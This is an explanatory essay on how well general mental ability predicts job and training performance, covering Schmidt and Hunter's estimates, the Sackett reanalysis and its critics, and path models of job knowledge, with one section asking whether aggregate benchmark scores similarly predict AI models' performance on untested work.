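# Does general intelligence predict performance in unfamiliar jobs, and does the same hold for AI models?

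## What does it mean to say that general ability predicts performance in a new job?

General mental ability (GMA) is what a broad set of reasoning, verbal and numerical tests measures in common. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose and train workers, have compared scores on hiring tests with later job performance since the early 1900s. Their best-known result comes from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which reviewed 85 years of this research and concluded that when employers hire people with no experience of the job, GMA predicts their performance and learning better than any other measure.

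People who evaluate AI models now reason in a similar way. They give a model many tests, combine the results into one score, and take a high score as a sign that the model will also do well at work it hasn't been tested on. How much the human finding supports this reasoning depends on what the finding means. It is easy to misread "predicts", which has a narrow statistical sense, and "new", which has two senses.

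### Correlation and the validity coefficient

In personnel research the test score is the predictor and the outcome it should forecast is the criterion. Suppose a firm tests five clerks, hires all of them whatever they scored, and counts a year later how many files each one handles in an hour. (The figures are invented.)

| Clerk | Test score | Files per hour | Score above or below average, in tens | Files above or below average | Product |
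|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 11 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 110 | 14 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| E | 120 | 13 | +2 | +1 | 2 |

The products add up to 5. The correlation is this sum divided by the square root of (sum of squared score differences × sum of squared file differences). That square root is √(10 × 10) = 10, so the correlation is 5/10 = .50. A correlation of +1 would mean that output rose with the score in a perfectly straight line, 0 that the two had no linear relation, and −1 that output fell in a perfectly straight line as the score rose. Psychologists call the correlation between a selection test and a criterion a validity coefficient.

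A coefficient of .50 means that if a person scores one standard deviation above average (the standard deviation measures how far people spread out around their average), the best guess is that they will perform half a standard deviation above average. Individuals can differ a lot from this prediction. Clerk C has an average score and is the slowest of the five, and clerk D outpaces clerk E. The test is useful because it improves the average over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the yearly gain per hire, compared with hiring at random, by multiplying the validity coefficient, the standard deviation of output in dollars, and the average standardised test score of those hired. They put the standard deviation of output at no less than 40% of salary, which is $16,000 in a job that pays $40,000. An employer who takes the top-scoring half of applicants hires people who score, on average,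 about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant. With a validity of .50, the gain is .50 × $16,000 × 0.8, or $6,400 a year per hire.

A validity coefficient only describes how people compare with one another. If every clerk in the table handled five fewer files, the correlation would still be .50. An employer can use the coefficient to decide which applicant to prefer, but judging whether that person will do the job well enough also requires a standard of adequate work and a measurement against it.

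### The g factor

Why should a test of arithmetic or vocabulary have anything to do with handling files? The usual answer starts from an observation of 1904. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell apart sounds, shades and weights. His cleanest results came from a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. He had their examination results in four subjects and a ranking of their musical ability, and he tested how fine a difference in pitch each boy could hear by playing pairs of notes on a monochord, an instrument with one string. The correlations were these:

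| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | .64 | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who did well on one measure tended to do well on every other, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some of the correlations are odd, such as a good ear for pitch going with success in Classics (.66) more than with success in music (.40). But only thirty-three boys gave complete results, and the pitch correlations in the table come from the twenty-two who took music lessons.

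Spearman's explanation was that each measure depends partly on something common to all of them and partly on something specific to itself. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their correlations with the common part. Two tests that correlate .9 and .7 with it should therefore correlate .63 with each other. It also follows that one subject's correlations with the other measures should be a constant multiple of another subject's. The ratio of the Classics correlations to the Mathematics ones is nearly constant for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but higher for pitch (1.47).

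Later psychologists call the common part the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among mental tests across people. Some tests depend on it more than others. After allowing for errors of measurement, Spearman put the ratio of common to specific influence at 99 to 1 for Classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics, about even for music, and 19 to 81 for judging weights. He also found that two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French ones, so very similar tasks are also related in ways the general factor does not explain. He warned that a correlation measures a tendency and has exceptions; the best musician in the school, for example, was far from the top in his studies.

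Spearman noted in a footnote that correlations among courses at Columbia University were lower and less regular than his own. He blamed specialisation, because students pick the studies that serve their purpose and divide their effort accordingly. To see the natural pattern, he wrote, one has to look where pupils meet "in every department on relatively equal terms." On this view, the size of the general factor depends on who takes the tests and how they have prepared, as well as on the tests. Whether the factor comes from a single capacity or many overlapping ones is a separate question that the correlations alone cannot settle.

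### How testers measure GMA

Spearman hoped his work would have a practical use. People had long complained that high marks in Greek syntax do not show that a man can command troops. Spearman proposed to measure how well each examination reflects general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for a given post compared with instruction, honesty, zeal and other factors. Personnel psychologists have since done much of this work.

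GMA refers to developed ability and implies nothing about inborn potential. Hunter (1986) used the phrase "general cognitive ability" for the ability an adult has developed by the time of testing, including through schooling. He preferred it to "intelligence" because lay readers take "intelligence" to mean genetic potential, which current tests do not measure. Researchers usually measure general cognitive ability by adding up scores on several tests. Much of the evidence comes from two American test batteries.

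The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) belonged to the United States Employment Service. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) describes it as a set of twelve tests that yield nine aptitude scores, ranging from verbal and numerical ability to finger dexterity. Each score has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The general score, G, is the sum of three tests: vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space. In his influential analyses, Hunter instead added the verbal and numerical aptitudes to G, which brings in a computation test and counts vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning twice.

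The second measure is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the American military uses to help decide who may enlist. The score combines four subtests of a longer battery, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB). The official ASVAB website lists them as arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, paragraph comprehension and word knowledge. Scores are percentiles, so a score of 90 means that the person did at least as well as 90% of a national sample of people aged 18 to 23 who took the battery in 1997.

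The GATB's G includes a spatial test, while the AFQT has none and includes learned mathematics. Researchers still treat both as measures of GMA. If nearly all mental tests share a common factor, the sum of scores on any reasonably broad set of tests will mostly reflect that factor, because the parts specific to each test partly cancel out. The same reasoning also implies that a general score should predict success about as well as a mixture of aptitudes chosen to suit the job. Hunter reported that tailored mixtures did no better except in very few special cases, and Schmidt and Hunter later defended the same conclusion in *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004).

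### What counts as doing well

"Job performance" in these studies usually means a supervisor's rating. Some studies instead use production records, such as pieces finished or sales made. Others use a work sample, a standardised test in which the person carries out actual tasks of the job. Schmidt and Hunter give the example of an applicant who has to repair a series of defective electric motors. Success in training is measured by grades or an instructor's rating. A job-knowledge test, usually written, covers the facts and procedures that a job requires, such as what a machinist must know about metal-cutting tools. Work samples and job-knowledge tests can serve as measures of performance for people already trained, or as predictors when an employer is choosing among experienced applicants.

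These measures do not agree closely. Salgado and Moscoso cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which ratings and objective measures of performance correlated only weakly. One reason may be that a work sample shows what a person can do when trying hard, while a rating reflects what the person does on ordinary days. Another is measurement error. In the GATB studies, two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlated .70 on average, while in other collections of data the correlation was nearer .52. The comparable reliability was .82 for grades, and Salgado and Moscoso used other research to estimate a reliability of .84 for work samples.

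Error in measuring job performance lowers a validity coefficient even when the test is good, and Spearman worked out a correction for it. In his demonstration, a man and a woman shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and their hits correlated only .52. The man's own rounds correlated .74 with each other and the woman's .36. Dividing .52 by √(.74 × .36) gives about 1, the correlation expected for two people aiming at the same things. Most of the validity coefficients that psychologists quote for GMA include a correction of this kind. It assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't help if supervisors consistently reward something other than good work. Worries about such measures led the American military to a large project on measuring job performance itself. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes the project's aims as developing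 ways to measure job performance and, if feasible, tying enlistment standards to the results.

### New to the worker, or new to everyone

A job can be new only to the person starting it, as welding is to an apprentice, or new to everyone, as when a technology creates work that nobody has done before. Nearly all the evidence on GMA concerns jobs of the first kind.

Schmidt and Hunter's claim is of the first kind. It is strong partly because an applicant who has never welded, for example, can't take a welding work sample or a test of welding knowledge. Work samples predict performance slightly better than GMA does among people who already know the trade, but GMA is the best predictor for beginners because testing it requires no knowledge of the job.

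Even here, the evidence for the claim is less direct than it might seem. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) distinguishes predictive from concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already hold the job and measure their performance at about the same time, so nobody in the sample is still a beginner. Concurrent results apply to newcomers only if ability affects their performance in much the same way.

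People who start an established job also get help from training courses, manuals, experienced colleagues, and supervisors who can recognise good work. In a job that is new to everyone, little of this help exists. At first there may also be no way to measure performance, because nobody yet knows what doing the job well looks like. That makes such jobs hard to study. The closest human evidence comes from experiments in which the rules of a task change without warning.

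Psychologists forecast performance in jobs for which they have no validity study. Schmidt and Hunter's (1998) main figure for GMA comes from an analysis of 515 jobs, and they argue that validity varies so little across settings and kinds of job that employers can apply such results to any job. This is called validity generalization, and much of the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) examines it for the GATB. It extends results to jobs that the researchers haven't studied but that people already do. Sackett and colleagues (2023) also point out that the studies behind the 1998 figure all date from before 1972.

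### The same inference for AI models

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as exam questions or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. An aggregate capability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, either by taking a plain average or by using a statistical method that accounts for some benchmarks being harder than others. In the comparison with human testing, models correspond to people and benchmarks to the tests in a battery.

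The argument about people can be extended to models. A vocabulary test looks nothing like a machinist's work, yet a combined score on vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial problems helps to forecast who will be a good machinist, because whatever the tests have in common is useful far beyond them. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, then there is a capability factor across models, as there is a g factor across people. A high aggregate score would then be evidence of something broader than success on the benchmark questions, and this broader ability should help with tasks that no benchmark covers. Evaluators of models even have an advantage, because some benchmarks ask for pieces of real work, such as fixing a bug in a program, and so are closer to a work sample than anything in the GATB's general score. An evaluator with no record of a model's performance on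 the task itself is in the same position as an employer considering a beginner, and can use the general measure instead.

In its strongest form, the conclusion is that models which score high across many benchmarks should do well on work that no benchmark covers. This claims more than a validity coefficient can show, because a correlation across models indicates only which models are likely to perform better than others, not how well any of them will perform. The conclusion also doesn't specify what kind of new work it covers. A task that no benchmark covers may be one that people have done and written about for decades, or one that nobody has ever done.

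## How strongly does general mental ability predict training success and job performance?

Estimates of how well general mental ability (GMA) predicts job performance have fallen by more than half since the 1990s. For a generation, psychologists quoted a validity coefficient of .51. A 2022 reanalysis put it at .31, and a meta-analysis of studies from this century put it at .22. The raw correlations behind these figures differ much less, at .28, .24 and .16. Most of the drop from .51 to .31 comes from one disputed statistical correction.

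The .51 comes from John Hunter's analysis of 515 jobs for the US Department of Labor, which Hunter and Hunter published in 1984. It covered more than 32,000 workers who took the GATB. Hunter sorted the jobs by complexity and found that validity rose with it, from .23 in unskilled jobs to .58 in professional and managerial ones. Schmidt and Hunter took .51 from the middle level, which includes skilled manual and mid-level office work and makes up 62% of American jobs. For training success they reported .56, and job complexity made almost no difference. Nearly all the training studies measured learning objectively rather than relying on an instructor's opinion.

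### How .28 became .51

In the medium-complexity jobs, the GATB's general score correlated .28 on average with supervisors' ratings. Hunter raised this figure in two steps.

He began with error in the ratings. The correction is Spearman's, except that psychologists divide only by the square root of the ratings' reliability (the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people):

corrected r = observed r ÷ √reliability

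The correlations are not corrected for error in the test, because an employer has to hire with the test as it is. They are corrected only for error in the measure of performance. Hunter assumed that this measure had a reliability of .60, so he divided the correlation of .28 by the square root of .60 (.775), which gave .36.

The next step was to correct for range restriction. A firm can rate only the people it has hired. If it hired those with high test scores, their scores lie closer together than the scores of all the applicants, and the correlation shrinks. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it is a poor guide to who is best within a professional team, where nearly everyone is tall. Let U be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation among those hired. Then:

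r among applicants = (U × r) ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Hunter estimated that the spread of workers' scores was only .67 times that of applicants' scores, so U was 1/.67, or 1.49. The average correlation in the early GATB studies, across all levels of job complexity, was .25. Correcting for unreliability gives .25 ÷ .775 = .32. In the correction for range restriction, the numerator is 1.49 × .32 = .48 and the denominator is √(1 + .32² × 1.22) = 1.06, which gives .45. The same two corrections raise the correlation for medium-complexity jobs from .28 to .50, which differs slightly from Hunter's .51, presumably because of rounding.

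### The case against the range correction

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the formula but object to the ratio of .67. Hunter didn't know how widely applicants' scores varied, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores to stand in for the spread among applicants to each job. About 80% of the GATB studies were concurrent, meaning they tested only people already in the job. In the rest, the employment service tested applicants but never showed the scores to the employer. So nobody in these studies got a job because of a GATB score.

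The workers' scores could still have been somewhat restricted in range, because employers chose them by other means, such as an interview, and people who do well in interviews tend to have higher GMA. This indirect effect is small. If the applicants' test scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation among those hired is

√(1 − ρ² × (1 − s²))

where ρ is the correlation between the hiring method and the test, and s is the spread that remains on the hiring method itself. A firm that hires the better half of its applicants leaves s at about .60. If it hired on the test, ρ is 1, the spread of test scores is also .60, and a large correction is right. If it hired on an interview that correlates .50 with the test, the spread is √(1 − .25 × .64) = .92. Even a firm that took only the top tenth of interviewees would leave .89.

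Employers who hired half of all applicants would have needed a selection method that correlates about .93 with the GATB to bring the spread down to .67. The correlations with GMA that Schmidt and Hunter report are much lower: .30 for structured interviews, .38 for unstructured ones, .48 for job-knowledge tests and .50 for questionnaires about a person's background. A later set of 264 GATB studies, run in much the same way, provides direct evidence. The ratio there was .94, which would justify a correction of about 6%.

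Sackett and colleagues found similar problems in European research. For a 2003 meta-analysis, Salgado and colleagues collected 120 studies but could estimate U in only 20, where it averaged 1.61. They applied that average to all 120 studies and raised the correlation from an observed .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies were concurrent. More than half of the estimates of U came from hiring rates, on the assumption that employers had chosen people by the test alone. This assumption can be badly wrong. Across 174 American universities, the average offer rate of 62% would imply a U of 1.54 if offers depended only on the SAT, the main admissions test, but the actual U was 1.2.

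Lacking a trustworthy ratio, Sackett and colleagues corrected the ability studies for error in the ratings and left the range alone:

| Studies | People | Observed | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Earlier figure with range correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GATB | 38,620 | .25 | .32 | .51 (medium-complexity jobs only) |
| Later GATB | 38,251 | .21 | .27 | none |
| Europe | 9,554 | .29 | .40 | .62 |
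| United Kingdom | 2,469 | .22 | .28 | .48 |

The corrected figures average .31, weighted by sample size. Sackett and colleagues concede that this may be a little low, since some restriction probably did occur. They estimate the highest plausible value at .34, or .36 if the reliability of ratings is .52 instead of .60. Both estimates assume that employers hired the top 5% of applicants by a method correlating .50 with the test.

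GMA also fell in the ranking of selection methods. In the revised ranking, structured interviews lead with .42, followed by job-knowledge tests (.40), the best kind of background questionnaire (.38), work samples (.33) and GMA (.31). Job-knowledge tests and work samples don't suit beginners, so for them only interviews and questionnaires rank above GMA. Schmidt and Hunter had already warned that some structured interviews include questions about job knowledge, which makes them unsuitable for beginners, so the average of .42 may not hold for people who have never done the work. The new ranking casts doubt on the old claim that nothing predicts a beginner's performance better than GMA, but doesn't refute it.

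### Studies from this century

Because the GATB studies are old, a team that included Sackett gathered newer ones. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples with 40,740 people, all from studies done this century. The average observed correlation with overall job performance is .16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies only, raises it to .22.

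The dispute about the ratio of .67 doesn't explain this drop, because the observed correlation is lower too. One possible reason is that manufacturing jobs dominated the old studies, and good performance in those jobs mostly meant the amount and quality of a person's output. Employers now also rate people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on GMA.

According to a Progress Focused blog post, *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024), a newer analysis by Steel and Fariborzi suggests that the correlation could be even lower, perhaps as low as .16, partly because earlier researchers used national norms where they needed data on applicants. A blog's summary is weak evidence for the figure, but the explanation matches the criticism of Hunter's ratio.

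### What the estimates mean for one person

If ability and performance both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, then with a validity of .51, a worker whose GMA is one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of people) has a 72% chance of performing above average. This chance is the share of the standard normal curve below r ÷ √(1 − r²), where r is the validity, which gives .51 ÷ .86 = .59.

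| Validity | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|
| .56 (training, 1998) | 75% |
| .51 (job performance, 1998) | 72% |
| .31 (job performance, 2022) | 63% |
| .22 (job performance, 2023) | 59% |
| 0 | 50% |

On the newest estimate, an employer who chooses the more able of two workers will be wrong about four times in ten, but the advantage still adds up over many hires. In the earlier example of a $40,000 job, cutting the validity from .50 to .22 reduces the yearly gain per hire from $6,400 to about $2,800, which is a good return on a test that costs little to give.

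### The replies to Sackett

In 2023 the journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* published commentaries on the revised estimates, including several that defended the old ones.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that workers are sorted by cognitive ability even where employers don't test for it, because employers look for people who can reason and learn, they ask for degrees, and people move towards jobs that suit their ability. But some of this sorting happens before anyone applies, so it narrows the range of ability among applicants as well as workers. The correction for range restriction should only undo the narrowing between applicants and workers.

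Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's figure on other grounds. State employment offices used the GATB to advise jobseekers on which jobs to try, so they argue that it made sense to use the spread of the whole workforce rather than that of one firm's applicants. Kulikowski explains the low ratio of .67 by people sorting themselves into jobs by GMA. Cucina and Hayes doubt that this sorting happens, because people judge their own ability poorly, and they found that only 4% of the GATB studies concerned jobs that required a degree. But they admit that nobody has a solid explanation of why the ratio was so low.

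Their point about purpose matters for unfamiliar work, because the right comparison group depends on the question. An employer choosing among applicants needs the correlation within that group. A careers adviser who wants to know how people of all kinds would fare in a job needs the correlation across the workforce, which will be higher if ability varies more across the workforce than among the applicants. Sackett's criticism is strongest against using the workforce correlation to answer the employer's question, as employers and textbooks mostly have.

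In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), Ones and Viswesvaran complain that Sackett and colleagues did not measure how restricted the range was in the concurrent studies of each selection method. Cucina and Hayes add that in an older meta-analysis of clerical jobs, the observed validity was .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones, which suggests that both had similar restriction. But the figures would also be similar if the employers in the predictive studies had ignored the scores, as they did with the GATB. Oh and colleagues described situations in which concurrent studies would have heavily restricted ranges. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied that such situations exist but are too uncommon to account for most of the studies in a meta-analysis. On the GATB, the ratio of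 .94 in the later studies seems to me the hardest fact for Hunter's defenders to explain.

Kulikowski also points out that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the .51 was for medium-complexity jobs and the .31 covers jobs of every kind. With only the correction for unreliable ratings, the early GATB studies give .36 for medium-complexity jobs and .32 for all jobs. Complexity therefore accounts for about .04 of the .20 difference, and the range correction for most of the rest.

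The effect of complexity itself survives the dispute. The last column below reverses the range correction in Hunter's figures, on the assumption that he used the ratio of .67 at every level:

| Complexity of job | Hunter's validity | Without the range correction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | .58 | .43 |
| Complex technical | .56 | .41 |
| Medium | .51 | .37 |
| Semi-skilled | .40 | .28 |
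| Unskilled | .23 | .16 |

This pattern makes the low figure for recent studies puzzling. Cucina and Hayes point out that American jobs have become more complex since the 1970s, which should have raised the validity of GMA. Either the newer ratings cover more than skill at the task, or the old pattern has weakened.

### Ratings and measured proficiency

The most substantial reply concerns the criterion. All the estimates from .51 down to .22 rest mainly on supervisors' ratings, and Cucina and Hayes argue that ratings are a poor measure of whether people can do their work. Supervisors see only part of what workers do, and office relationships colour their judgment. A meta-analysis by Hayes and colleagues, in a 2003 government report, gives the correlations of several reasoning tests with three criteria. These are the raw figures, before any correction:

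| Reasoning test | Training | Work simulation | Supervisor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | .42 | .47 | .20 |
| Verbal | .41 | .38 | .14 |
| Logic-based | .46 | .46 | .17 |
| Nonverbal | .18 | .32 | .11 |

The correlations with ratings are close to those in Sackett's data, while the correlations with work simulations are two to three times as high. These simulations are simplified versions of the job's tasks that also test knowledge of procedures, so their correlations may be higher partly because they resemble tests. This is less of a concern with hands-on measures, which are work samples used to measure job performance. Cucina and Hayes recalculated averages from data Hunter published in 1983. After correcting for unreliability but not for range restriction, they found that GMA correlated .49 with hands-on performance in 11 samples and .27 with supervisors' ratings in 12 samples.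 Each set of samples included more than 3,000 people.

Military research has found similar results. In Project A, a large US Army study, GMA correlated .43 with soldiers' core technical proficiency before correction for range restriction and .63 after it. It correlated only .15, after correction, with a factor drawn from ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers. The proficiency score included written knowledge tests, which probably raised its correlation with GMA. A newer meta-analysis by Cucina and colleagues, so far a conference poster, uses only hands-on tests from four branches of the military and estimates the validity of the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) at .44.

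Sackett answers that a hands-on test measures people at their best (maximum performance), whereas employers usually care about typical performance over months. Effort and reliability count for more in typical performance, so GMA should count for less. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so clear. Researchers often tell participants that results are for research only, which gives them little reason to try their hardest. Personality also predicted soldiers' technical proficiency (.26) better than it predicted their ratings (.18), which would be surprising if the proficiency tests had removed differences in motivation.

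Both sides could be right, because GMA can predict fairly well whether someone will master the tasks of a job but only weakly predict how a supervisor will later rate the person overall. Mastery is at least as relevant as supervisor ratings to the question of unfamiliar work, and the evidence still supports correlations of around .4 to .5 between GMA and mastery.

The evidence on training has held up best. Schmidt and Hunter's .56 relied on the same range correction that Sackett rejects, but other data give similar results. Cucina and Hayes cite a correlation of .55 from ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees, and one of .44 between the AFQT and final grades among 224,048 military trainees, which rises to .49 after adjusting for unreliable grades. These figures also include range corrections, but the case for correcting them is much stronger than it was for the GATB because the military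 selects recruits by their test scores. Three of the four reasoning tests in the table above correlate more than .40 with training results without any corrections.

The dispute continues. In 2025, six of the critics (Kulikowski, Cucina, Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran) argued in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* that employers and universities should keep using the tests.

### Forecasting for a job that nobody has studied

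Until the 1970s, most personnel psychologists would have refused to make such a forecast. Studies of the same test in apparently identical jobs gave very different validities. Researchers concluded that workplaces differed in ways job analysts couldn't detect, so an employer had to run a new study every time.

Schmidt and Hunter showed that much of this disagreement was due to chance. A typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is .25 everywhere and each firm tests 50 people, the standard error of each firm's correlation is about (1 − .25²) ÷ √49, or .13. About 95% of firms will then find a correlation between about 0 and .5, so by chance alone one firm may conclude that the test is useless and another that it is excellent.

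Validity generalization is a method for estimating how much a test's true validity differs from one setting to another. Researchers collect many studies and calculate how much their results vary. They then subtract the variation that small samples would produce by chance and the variation due to differences in rating reliability and range restriction. The variation that remains is the estimate, and if it is small, the average validity is a good forecast for a setting that nobody has studied.

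In the 2023 meta-analysis, the mean validity was .22 and the remaining standard deviation, called the residual SD, was .11. If true validities follow a normal curve, about 80% of them should fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, between .08 and .36. About one job in ten would fall below that range and one in ten above it. A worker one standard deviation above average in GMA has a 53% chance of above-average performance at a validity of .08 and a 65% chance at .36. Only about one job in forty would have a validity below zero.

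A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that more able people will do better in an unstudied job, but much less confident about how much better. Schmidt and Hunter's own validity figures range from .23 to .58 across levels of job complexity, which fits poorly with their stronger claim that validity hardly varies even between kinds of job. Sackett and colleagues' estimate of .31 also had a residual SD of .14, which implies a range from .13 to .49. Some of that variation will come from differences between tests and between rating forms rather than between jobs. Knowing how complex the new job is should help to place it within the range.

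All this assumes that the new job is a random draw from the same pool as the jobs in the collection. The residual SD describes how much validity varies among jobs that people already do and supervisors already rate, so it doesn't measure how far validity might shift in a kind of work outside that pool.

### Do narrower abilities add anything?

Hunter found that mixtures of aptitudes tailored to a job, such as one that emphasizes spatial ability for a job that needs it, rarely predict better than a general score. Ree and colleagues found support for this in large military samples, where specific abilities added very little to predictions that already included a general factor from the ASVAB.

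Overlap between the tests can explain this. Suppose GMA has a validity of .31, a narrow ability has a validity of .25, and the two correlate at .80. The best combination of both has a validity of .31, so the narrow test adds nothing. If they correlate at only .40, the combination reaches .34. A narrow ability has to be fairly independent of GMA to add much, so studies that mostly test vocabulary, arithmetic and other abilities close to GMA will find little gain, even if less closely related abilities would add more.

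Some evidence suggests that the choice of tests matters. In the hands-on military data that Cucina and Hayes report, the AFQT had a validity of .44, while the military's aptitude indices, which combine subtests to suit groups of jobs, had a validity of .55. A general score based on a broader set of tests than the AFQT might have narrowed the difference.

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers, depending on how they divide the credit between the tests. In the example with a correlation of .80, the two tests together account for 9.6% of the differences in performance. If researchers enter GMA into the calculation first, it is credited with all 9.6%. If they enter the narrow ability first, it is credited with 6.3%, and GMA adds only 3.4%. Relative-importance analysis averages over the possible orders, and here it would give the narrow ability about a third of the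 credit. That may be the fairer account of how the two tests relate to performance, but an employer who already has the GMA score still wouldn't predict performance any better by adding the narrow test.

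## Why does ability predict performance, and does it work through job knowledge?

The usual explanation is that people with higher GMA learn more from the same training and experience, and that this learning makes them better at the job. An apprentice machinist who follows the lesson on cutting speeds will later spoil fewer parts than one who gets lost in it, even if neither does much reasoning at the lathe. On this account, GMA tests predict performance only because they predict learning. That would explain why vocabulary and arithmetic scores predict success in work that involves little of either, and why GMA predicts training results better than other outcomes.

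Hunter (1983) described both this account and a direct effect of ability on performance. Where a job calls for reasoning, planning or memory, an abler person should work faster and more smoothly than a less able person with the same job knowledge. Hunter expected ability to matter especially where workers must adjust to new circumstances or changing requirements. The direct effect should be small where manuals and training programmes can cover the whole job. The distinction matters for unfamiliar work because job knowledge takes time to learn, while a direct effect can operate on the first day. Hunter used path analysis to separate the two effects.

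### How path analysis works

Path analysis tests a causal story against a set of correlations. The researcher draws an arrow from each supposed cause to each of its effects and calculates a path coefficient for each arrow. The coefficient is the number of standard deviations the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes of the same effect stay fixed.

Hunter's diagram has arrows from GMA to job knowledge, from job knowledge to performance, and from GMA directly to performance. The tracing rule gives the correlation that such a diagram implies between any two variables, by multiplying the coefficients along each route that connects them and adding the products. A route can run forwards along the arrows, or backwards to a common cause and then forwards. Routes through a common cause count because two effects of the same cause will correlate even if neither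 influences the other, as the heights of two brothers do.

Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, gives the figures for civilian jobs. GMA correlated .80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlated .80 with performance. Suppose that GMA affects performance only through knowledge, which psychologists call full mediation. There is then no direct arrow and only one route, so GMA and performance should correlate

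.80 × .80 = .64

The correlation in the civilian data must have been higher, because *General mental ability in the world of work* gives a direct coefficient of .31. If GMA has a direct effect, some of the .80 between knowledge and performance comes from GMA acting on both, along the backward route. The arrow from knowledge to performance, k, is therefore smaller than .80:

.80 = k + (.80 × .31), so k = .55

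Adding the two routes from GMA to performance gives

.31 + (.80 × .55) = .75

About .44 of the .75 correlation comes through knowledge and .31 is direct. The .75 follows from the other figures and is not a separate measurement, but working backward from it also gives the direct effect. This is the excess over .64 divided by the share of the differences in knowledge that GMA doesn't explain: (.75 − .64) ÷ (1 − .80²) = .31.

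Correlations this high depend heavily on statistical corrections. Cucina and Hayes's figure from Hunter's 1983 data, without a range correction, was .49. An excessive correction for the range of GMA would enlarge both routes in the same proportion, so it would exaggerate the total effect without changing the split between them. Error in the knowledge test does distort the split, because an unreliable test misses part of what people know, and the calculation then counts the effect of the missing knowledge as a direct effect of GMA.

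With three variables and all three arrows, a researcher can always find coefficients that reproduce the correlations exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. Removing an arrow makes the model testable. Without the direct arrow from ability to performance, the correlation between them should be .64 given the civilian figures, and a clearly different correlation would count against full mediation.

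### Experience and supervisors' ratings

Hunter's 1983 analysis pooled 14 studies with 3,264 people and included supervisors' ratings as a fourth variable. Ability mainly affected how much job knowledge people acquired. Job knowledge affected both work-sample performance and ratings, and work-sample performance also affected ratings. Ability had no direct effect on ratings. This helps to explain why ability predicts measured proficiency so much better than it predicts supervisors' ratings, because each further link in the causal chain multiplies the correlation by a number below 1.

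Workers also gain job knowledge through experience, which Hunter's first model left out. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added experience to the model, using four studies with a total of 1,474 people in jobs of intermediate complexity. They averaged two to three years of experience, but this varied widely. Experience had a substantial direct effect on job knowledge and a smaller one on work-sample performance. The effects of GMA were similar in pattern and size. Job knowledge was the strongest determinant of work-sample performance.

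When Schmidt and colleagues held experience constant, the effect of ability on job knowledge rose substantially. An invented example shows why. Suppose ability and experience are unrelated and each has a path of .50 to knowledge, so each accounts for a quarter of the variance in knowledge. Among people with equal experience, only three quarters of that variance remains, and the path from ability becomes .50 ÷ √.75, or .58. Trainees who all start on the same day have equal experience in the job, so ability should predict what they learn more strongly than it predicts knowledge among workers of mixed seniority.

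Borman, White and colleagues (1991), in *Models of Supervisory Job Performance Ratings*, tested Hunter's model on 4,362 US Army soldiers in nine jobs and partly confirmed it. The model did not need the direct effects of ability on proficiency or of job knowledge on ratings. In the version that remained, ability affected knowledge, knowledge affected proficiency, and proficiency affected ratings. Borman and colleagues attributed this to the soldiers' similar levels of experience. Dropping the direct effect of knowledge on ratings is hard to reconcile with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that knowledge affected ratings several times more strongly than work-sample performance did. The studies agree on the link from ability to knowledge but disagree about what shapes supervisors' ratings.

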